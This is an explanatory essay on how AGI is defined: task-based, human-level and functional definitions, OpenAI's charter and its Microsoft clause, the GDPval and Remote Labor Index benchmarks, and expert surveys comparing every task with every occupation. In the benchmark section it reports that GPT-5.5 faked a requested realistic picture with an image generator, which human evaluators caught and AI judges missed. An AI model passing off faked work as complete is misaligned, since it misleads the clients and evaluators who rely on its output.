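# Functional and task-based definitions of artificial general intelligence, and the objections to them

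## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested name for artificial intelligence with broad abilities at or above the human level. Unlike a program that beats people at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI would be good at most of what people can do, including things its makers never had in mind. Nearly everyone who uses the term would accept that much, but they disagree about the specifics. Some people mean a machine that thinks about as well as an educated adult. Others mean AI that could do most paid work, or a population of machines that could carry on if no people were left alive. There is no particular reason to expect all of these in the same decade.

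### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "AGI" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that self-replicating machines would make an armed peace between equal powers unstable, since whoever started building first would soon be far ahead. Gubrud thought AI could have much the same effect without nanotechnology, because factories and armies are limited by their reliance on people, who need rest. The paper defines advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. The systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud's examples ranged from managing a mine or a factory to planning a battle, and the paper notes that a fully automated production system is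 "by definition potentially self-replicating". The idea of machines that run and reproduce their own industry, which underlies some of the newest definitions, therefore dates back to the earliest known use of the term.

AI researchers were unaware of the paper and arrived at the name independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial to keep. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel had reservations about the new name too, because no real system is totally general and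 nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is.

The term "artificial general intelligence" implied a criticism of the state of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, attributes its popularity to researchers who thought that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn their colleagues away from broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considered it "a pejorative" aimed at everybody else. From 2008, AGI enthusiasts held their own annual conference.

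When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts for a 2014 paper, they avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would tie their questionnaire to a particular group. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead, as the timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* records. But AGI stuck. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, put the term into its founding charter in 2018 and took a large investment from Microsoft in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes a clause in their partnership under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened. According to documents reported in the press, they agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able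 to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Six months later OpenAI (2026) made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

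Companies have since begun using the term in product announcements. In September 2026, the science journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI had said AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. Musser thinks that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others. This disagreement over definitions is also a problem for lawmakers. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation that fits every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

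### Tasks, minds and functions

Anyone who defines AGI must first decide what to measure. At a power plant, for example, one could list the jobs people do and check how many of them an AI can do. One could test whether the AI has the memory, reasoning and perception of a competent operator. Or one could take the people away and see whether the plant still produces electricity a year later. Most proposals fall into three families, one for each of these approaches.

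Task-based definitions judge AI by the share of human tasks or jobs it can do at a stated standard. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", meaning jobs that people ordinarily hold. The best-known task-based definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Katja Grace and colleagues have used another in surveys of AI experts since 2016, defining high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

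Human-level definitions compare mental abilities instead. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and test the AI on each much as psychologists test people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also sets out a cognitive framework, and builds on the "Levels of AGI" that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. The levels fall between the two families of definitions. They grade a system by how it performs on a wide range of tasks relative to people of differing skill, but the tasks must include some that test a mental ability, such as learning something new.

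Functional definitions are based on whether AI can keep an economy or a civilisation running by itself, rather than on a list of tasks or a battery of tests. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, describes a "self-sufficient" AI population as one in which, if every human died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". According to Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had earlier proposed testing whether AI with robot bodies could continue civilisation after all humans vanished. An advantage of this approach is that it covers work nobody thought to write down. An AI might pass every item on a list of power-plant jobs and still fail to keep the plant running because of a small fault that an experienced worker would have fixed easily.

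A functional definition of AGI concerns only what a system can do, so one could accept it while believing that no machine will ever think or feel anything. This use of "functional" is unrelated to functionalism, the philosophical theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of.

The $100 billion test measured money. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that measure because the iPhone also earns billions without being generally intelligent. François Chollet, whose 2019 work on measuring intelligence led to a well-known series of reasoning tests, would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that skill at any particular task is a poor guide to intelligence, however many tasks one adds.

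### The other choices

A definition also has to specify which humans AI is compared with. Müller and Bostrom's survey used a typical human. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such adults. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets the bar above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Functional definitions compare AI with a whole society and its division of labour, because nobody can mine quartz, etch a chip and run a power grid alone.

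A definition also has to set a standard of performance and the share of tasks on which the AI must meet it. These requirements are separate, as Musser illustrates with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's charter leaves unclear both what "most" means and which tasks qualify. Requiring "every" task instead of "most" can add many years to the time AI takes to meet the definition if the last few tasks are the hard ones. An average score can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% on their scale with no long-term memory, and be badly impaired by it. Averages hardly matter in functional definitions, because brilliance at chip design, for example, doesn't make up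 for failing to supply a data centre with cooling water.

A definition has to settle what counts as "the AI", which is easy to overlook. It might be one model on its own, a model with search engines and other software, or many copies working together. Hendrycks and colleagues regard reliance on a search tool as a "contortion" that hides a weak memory, whereas Musser describes language models as broad partly because they can call on other software where they are weak. Amodei imagines millions of copies of one model, able to work separately or together, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Cotra's unit is larger still and includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain all of this.

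The idea of AGI used to include physical work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later "coffee test" required a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry while software advanced quickly, and according to Mitchell the common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, the Levels of AGI treat physical ability as adding to a system's generality but not as necessary for it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude it because they want to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors".

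Finally, a definition has to settle whether it depends on capability (what a system could do if someone put it to work), deployment (what people have put it in place to do), or both. Morris and colleagues use capability alone, since legal, ethical and safety concerns may keep people from deploying a capable system. Cotra's milestone depends on both. Suppose AI could run power plants through robots, but people still did the work by hand. If those people died, the AIs might not be able to build the robots in time to save the grid, so they would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra calls this "a feature rather than a bug" and expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can, with a delay of a couple of years at most. If she is right, the distinction matters little for forecasting, but it would matter a great deal if factories and mines took twenty years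 to refit.

A definition also has to settle whether an AI's capability depends on the machinery it has. An AI that could run a chip factory if it had a million robots may be the same software as an AI that already has them. Buterin's test assumes the AI has robot bodies, while Cotra's AIs have to start with whatever exists at the time.

| Definition | What it measures | Compared with | Threshold | Unit | Physical work | Capability or deployment |
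|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Better at most of it | Autonomous systems | Not excluded | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues' survey term | Tasks | Human workers | Every task, better and more cheaply | Unaided machines | Included | Capability |
| Levels of AGI | Range of tasks, including learning | People of differing skill | Graded | One system | Optional | Capability |
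| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Full marks | One system | Excluded | Capability |
| Buterin | Civilisation continuing | Humanity | No humans needed | AI in robot bodies | Included | Capability |
| Cotra | AI population surviving and growing | Humanity | No humans needed, indefinitely | AIs, robots and industry | Included | Both |

### Why forecasts come apart

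Suppose two forecasters agree on what AI will do and when. Both expect AI to do most office work to a professional standard in 2029, robots to do most manual jobs in 2040, and the mines, chip factories and power plants behind AI to run without people in 2055. (The dates are made up.) If they define AGI differently, one may say it will arrive in 2029 and the other in 2055. A reader who saw only those two dates would think they disagreed deeply about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates comes from such differences in definition, but that some real disputes about the facts remain.

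People can even seem to contradict themselves this way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel discussion where people expected AGI within five years and also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. The moderator had defined AGI as AI that can do absolutely everything the best human experts can do, and under that definition the two forecasts are very odd together. When Cotra pressed them, they retreated from the definition and said that we more or less have AGI already.

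One remedy is to use separate terms for different milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues keep "AGI" for the human-level mind. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that make human labour economically obsolete, including physical tasks, and "Self-Sustaining AI" for systems that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend themselves. They say that some of these could come before AGI and some after. Cotra mostly avoids the term "AGI", and points out that changing the milestone can reverse who sounds more optimistic. She does not think we have AGI yet, but she thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and she bets that many of the people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy.

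## OpenAI's definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The charter uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It doesn't explain how to count the work or who should make the comparison. The definition caught on anyway, probably because it sounds testable.

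OpenAI doesn't always use this definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on the company's "about" page, defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called AGI "a weakly defined term" in 2025 and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". His description, which *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* presents alongside the charter's, doesn't mention the economy or require human-level ability in most fields. Altman published new company principles in April 2026, which put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

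### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is older than OpenAI. When Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005, he pointed to the job classifications in America's Job Bank, an online service for job seekers (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

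Nilsson set a lower bar than OpenAI in one respect, because the machines only had to do the jobs acceptably, not better than humans. An engineer could cover the list by building a separate machine for each job, but Nilsson argued against this and wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. OpenAI's phrase doesn't require a system to be educable. Read literally, it would allow a thousand unrelated, narrow programs to count together as AGI. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, since "general" would then mean very little.

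### Autonomous, outperform, valuable

The amount of human help a "highly autonomous" system can have makes a large difference to how useful it is. In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models office tasks that took a professional 404 minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished them about 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply. But someone has to check the result, which took an expert 109 minutes, and then do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5's work beat the professional's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the expected time is about 5 minutes for the model, 109 for checking and 246 for redoing, or 360 in all, which is only about 12% faster than the professional working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been quicker working alone. This calculation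 slightly favors the professional, since it assumes that nobody needs to check the human's work. A model that needs this much checking is a useful assistant, but it is hard to call it highly autonomous.

"Outperform" could mean beating the average person, the average person in that job, or the best. An employer would probably compare the AI with whoever else is available at the price. The result also depends on how ties are counted. By February 2026, experts preferred the work of a later model, GPT-5.2 on its "xhigh" setting, in 50% of comparisons on the same test and called another 21% a tie. So the model did at least as well as professionals 71% of the time, but outperformed them only half the time.

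A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A doctor who occasionally made catastrophic errors would not keep the job, even if they wrote better notes than most colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade the cases GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% were rated catastrophic, a category for errors like giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

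"Economically valuable work" most naturally means work that people pay for. Oddly, on this reading, looking after a child counts if a nanny does it but not if a parent does. The definition also includes physical work, since builders, cleaners and farm workers all earn wages. An AI without a physical body could therefore meet the definition only by outperforming humans at enough other work to make up "most" of the total.

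### The trouble with "most"

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task and pays $100 million a year in wages. An AI outperforms people at 70 of the 100, but these are the lower-paid ones and account for only $40 million of the wages. The AI is then better at most of the work if we count kinds of task (70%), but not if we count pay (40%). It may well be better at most of the work by hours too, since badly paid tasks can account for less than half of wages but more than half of everyone's working time.

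The percentage of tasks at which an AI outperforms humans depends on how finely the work is divided. A list that has "bookkeeping" as one item will give a different percentage for the same AI than a list that splits it into twelve. Even the most detailed categories in O*NET, the US labour department's database of occupations, can be broad. One of them, "Retrieve information from electronic sources", could describe an afternoon of a librarian's work or a large part of a lawyer's career.

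Weighting by pay avoids this problem but has another: pay changes once people start using the AI. Suppose competition among AI companies cuts the price of the 70 automated kinds of task by 90%. Customers who buy the same amount as before now spend $4 million on them instead of $40 million. They spend the $36 million saved on work that only people do well, some of it in the 30 remaining kinds of task and some in 50 new kinds.

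| Stage | Kinds of task at which AI is better | Share of spending on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses the AI | 70 of 100 (70%) | $40m of $100m (40%) |
| Automated work becomes 90% cheaper | 70 of 100 (70%) | $4m of $64m (6%) |
| Savings go to old and new human work | 70 of 150 (47%) | $4m of $100m (4%) |

By the last row the AI fails on both measures, although it can still do everything it could do at the start. It fails by pay because its success has made the work it does cheap. This result assumes that customers don't buy more of that work when its price falls. If they bought ten times as much, they would still be spending $40 million on it.

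The definition could use a fixed list of work, such as the work that existed in 2018, so that an AI's score couldn't fall just because the economy had changed. But a fixed list becomes a weaker test of general intelligence as it ages. Most people worked on the land in 1800, so tractors and combine harvesters would have gone a long way towards meeting a definition based on that year's work.

The alternative is to keep updating the list and see whether the AI can keep up. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may differ from earlier machines in this respect. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but when those people retrained, the calculators couldn't do their new jobs. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, and hadn't merely been fitted to a particular set of tasks, would probably have enough general ability to do the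 new jobs too. In that case, the situation in the last row of the table would never arise, or wouldn't last long.

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects something like this in *Import AI 464*. He accepts that people will invent new kinds of work and use AI to do their own jobs better, but he is betting that they can't do so faster than AI systems improve and learn to use the same tools. If he is right, how one weights the tasks matters much less, because AI will soon be ahead on every weighting. Otherwise, AI could go on taking over work for decades without ever doing most of it.

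### Two attempts to measure it

Patwardhan and colleagues built the GDPval test around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those in which an AI model classified at least 60% of tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment buyer.

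The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and one or more by AI. Each comparison took more than an hour. Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some of the AI work was identifiable even without labels, because xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The $3 trillion figure overstates how much work GDPval tests. Registered nurses are one of the 44 occupations, and all $323 billion of their wages counts towards the total, but GDPval has no physical tasks, such as inserting a drip. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that involves a lot of tacit knowledge (know-how that people haven't written down), proprietary software or communication between people. The 220 tasks touch on 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks they counted, or 14%.

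The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance jobs that clients had already bought. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, paid freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for samples of their past jobs. Each sample included the brief, any files the freelancer had needed and the finished product. The final set has 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total, drawn from 550 of these samples and a few from elsewhere, in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some over 100. Three evaluators compare the AI's version of a project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

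Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical work, jobs that require a team or conversations with the client, open-ended contracts, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them. That makes sense for tracking progress at the frontier, but it lowers AI's scores, which makes the index a poor guide to whether AI can do *most* remote work.

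The weighting problem affects both tests. GDPval's graded set has five tasks for every occupation, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Mazeika and colleagues report their results by pay as well as by count. In their first round, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money, because it succeeded mainly on cheap ones. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 and GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180, so which of the two did more economically valuable work depends on the weighting. The numbers are so small that one expensive project either way would change the order.

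They value each project at what the human charged, even though the average AI attempt cost $2.34. In effect, they hold both the list of projects and their prices fixed. A separate measure, "autoflation", tracks how much the total cost of the projects falls when the buyer gives each one to the cheapest human or AI able to do it.

### The scores in 2026

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two tests in February 2026, when the top score was 74% on GDPval, counting wins and ties, and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Whether AI seemed to have reached "most economically valuable work" therefore depended on the test. The scores differ partly because GDPval tasks mostly involve research and documents and take about seven hours, while Remote Labor Index projects take several times longer and usually have to look or sound right, which is harder for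 AI models. Brand and Burnham add that the early Remote Labor Index scores probably understated what the models could do, because the models had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software.

Scores on the index then rose quickly. The July 2026 update, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Clark and others cite 16.1% for Fable 5, an early figure based on 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.) Some of the improvement over 2025 comes from the test setup, which now gives models up to 24 hours, a full set of professional software and a second AI that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. This seems fair, since OpenAI's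 definition is about "systems".

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project that helps explain the gap, GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it, but it produced a crude 3D shape and faked the picture with an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges cannot yet reliably operate the software needed to do that. Until they can, people will have to check any claim that AI outperforms humans at this sort of work.

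Both tests also give the model tasks that somebody has already defined and written down. In most jobs, working out what needs doing is part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require the model to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tried six models, including newer ones such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch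 sets for an employee.

Results are similar on another recent test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9%. These figures are far above any from 2025 and may soon be surpassed. But Brand and Burnham think that even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers already do.

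### What task-based definitions are good for

A task-based definition lets people settle at least some questions by looking. Two philosophers who will never agree on whether a machine understands architecture can still agree on whether a client would accept its floor plan. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other about 94% of the time on whether an AI had done the job. (Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets better and its mistakes get harder to spot.)

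Such a definition can also provide early warning. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took less than a year, and a government can act on that trend without deciding what percentage would count as "most". Mazeika and colleagues could detect progress even while nearly every attempt was failing, because they had evaluators compare two AI systems' attempts at the same project and judge which came closer to success. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so statistics on adoption and growth show a technology's effects late. A test of what AI can do provides earlier evidence, though it doesn't predict how long employers will take to respond.

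An employer deciding whether to hire, or a ministry planning retraining, wants to know which work AI can do and at what cost. In GDPval's first results, the best models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale work but lagged well behind in other sectors. A ministry would learn much more from results like these than from a score for working memory. Chollet may well be right that skill at tasks is a poor measure of intelligence, but that need not matter to someone who only wants the tasks done. A more practical worry is that an AI could do well on every task separately and still be unable to run a business, which involves keeping hundreds of tasks consistent with one another over months.

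### The definition in a contract

An approximate "most" is good enough for spotting a trend, but Microsoft and OpenAI needed a more exact definition for the clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights once AGI arrived. When OpenAI announced the partnership in July 2019, it offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter. Willison remarks that an agreement like this needs "something a little more concrete".

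A court could probably have applied the reported $100 billion profit threshold of 2023 more easily than the charter, because the threshold was a number. But the AI only needed the *ability* to generate the profits, so lawyers could still have argued over a forecast. The threshold also had little to do with the original idea. An AI that did most of the world's work might make only a modest profit if several companies sold equally good AIs and competition drove down the price, as in the toy economy.

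In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to the expert panel instead. They also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. It had been paying 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

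The Decoder reports that the immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The companies also dropped the clause before they had to apply it, so the difficulty of defining AGI doesn't fully explain its removal. Still, every revision relied less on the meaning of "AGI" and more on things that are easy to check, and the final version relies on dates.

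The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. Because this condition depends on both a vague definition and a forecast, OpenAI has much room to decide for itself whether it has been met.

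Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here. Under the old terms, the expert panel would have reviewed a formal declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights would have depended on its decision. Under the new terms, neither the licence nor the payments depend on whether Brockman was right.

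## Expert surveys: every task versus every occupation

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every human task, and others when machines would be able to do every human occupation. The two questions look almost the same, but in all three surveys the forecast dates for occupations were more than sixty years later than those for tasks.

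*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 round of the survey. The team emailed everyone it could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. About 15% replied.

### The two questions

Each respondent got one of two questions at random. The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 people gave dates for the "full automation of labor", which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both questions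 also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so an occupation counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if every employer still hires people.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years when the average reached 10% and 50%.

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
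|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates are too old to use as a current forecast. In 2023, respondents thought that solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks in the survey. Less than three years later, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discussed an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Grace ran another round in 2024 and said in *FAQ* (2025), a post about the survey's methods, that the results were "coming soon". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The gap between tasks and occupations remains interesting because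 both groups were looking at the same technology in the same month.

### Why the gap is puzzling

A nurse's job might consist of giving injections, keeping records, calming patients, noticing when something is wrong and handing over to the next shift. If machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, that includes all of these, and a hospital would not need a nurse. The same goes for any other occupation, so HLMI seems to imply the full automation of labour.

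"Every task" includes things that nobody does for a living, and the occupations question only requires that machines *could be built*. So for any given year, the probability that every occupation is automatable should be at least as high as the probability that machines can do every task. Respondents gave the opposite answer in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

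Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers from 2023, so the averaging didn't cause it. Among people asked to name the year of a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those asked for probabilities by fixed years, the median respondent gave tasks a 50% chance within 40 years but occupations only a 10% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random to two large groups, so the gap must come from the questions and not from differences between the groups.

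### Testing the explanations

Respondents may have had no settled opinion and reacted to details of presentation. The survey has good evidence that such details matter. Answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when people named the year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year. The gap between tasks and occupations is larger (24 years for tasks, 93 for occupations), but it could have a similar cause.

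The order of the questions is a plausible cause of the gap. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that too. Anyone who has just decided that, say, judges' work won't be automatable until 2110 can't consistently say that all occupations will be automatable by 2050. The people who answered about tasks didn't get this prompt, so they could pick a date for "every task" without thinking of the hardest one. Grace and colleagues could test this by asking some respondents to name and date the last task to become automatable before asking them about HLMI. If those respondents gave dates for HLMI decades later than the others did, the order of the questions would explain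 much of the gap.

The tasks question also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the occupations question did not. Perhaps the people who answered about occupations were allowing for wars and other disasters. But Adamczewski's figures for the original method put the chance for occupations at only 20% in 2051, when the chance for tasks is already above 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to see about a 60% chance that some disaster would hold AI back until 2051. That is a very pessimistic view, so the clause probably explains only a small part of the gap.

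Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. Wiblin points out that programming is only one part of what researchers at AI companies do, and a shrinking part as AI takes it over. Automation of the messier parts could lag behind by many years. Experience in the job also matters, even for programming tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares them with professionals who have never seen the code. Wiblin thinks an employee who works with the same code every day might sometimes need only a tenth of the time those professionals take.

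This is a good reason to expect that AI will do many tasks long before it can take over a job, but it doesn't justify giving the two questions different dates, because deciding what to do next, remembering what a client said in March and keeping a project on course are tasks too. A respondent who thought these were the hard part should have given a late date for HLMI as well. More likely, the word "task" made respondents think of something short and well defined. They all also had to estimate dates for a few of the survey's 39 individual tasks, which include folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay.

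In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that the gap may arise because some people pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The wording doesn't support this, since "every task" covers plumbing as much as accounting, and the other answers don't fit it well either. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, management, and arts and media came next, and building and repair work was not in the top five. However, many respondents were computer scientists and may have been thinking of their own jobs. Respondents also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI.

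The last explanation is that respondents confused feasibility with adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works, and it is easy to forget the instruction to consider only feasibility. RAND's report on how to interpret AGI forecasts makes this mistake. It describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's wording rules that out. (According to the report, language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers checked the facts.) Researchers filling in the questionnaire for $50 could have made the same mistake.

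The spread of the answers also fits this explanation. Adamczewski found that forecasts for occupations in 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, while forecasts for tasks never split this way. A disagreement about technology should have split the task forecasts too. The clusters make more sense if some respondents were estimating when machines could do every job, and others when society would actually hand every job over to them, which many people may expect never to happen. This isn't proof, since nobody asked respondents what they had in mind. But confusion about adoption, together with the order of the questions, seems a more likely cause of the gap than robotics.

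### An easier milestone with a later date

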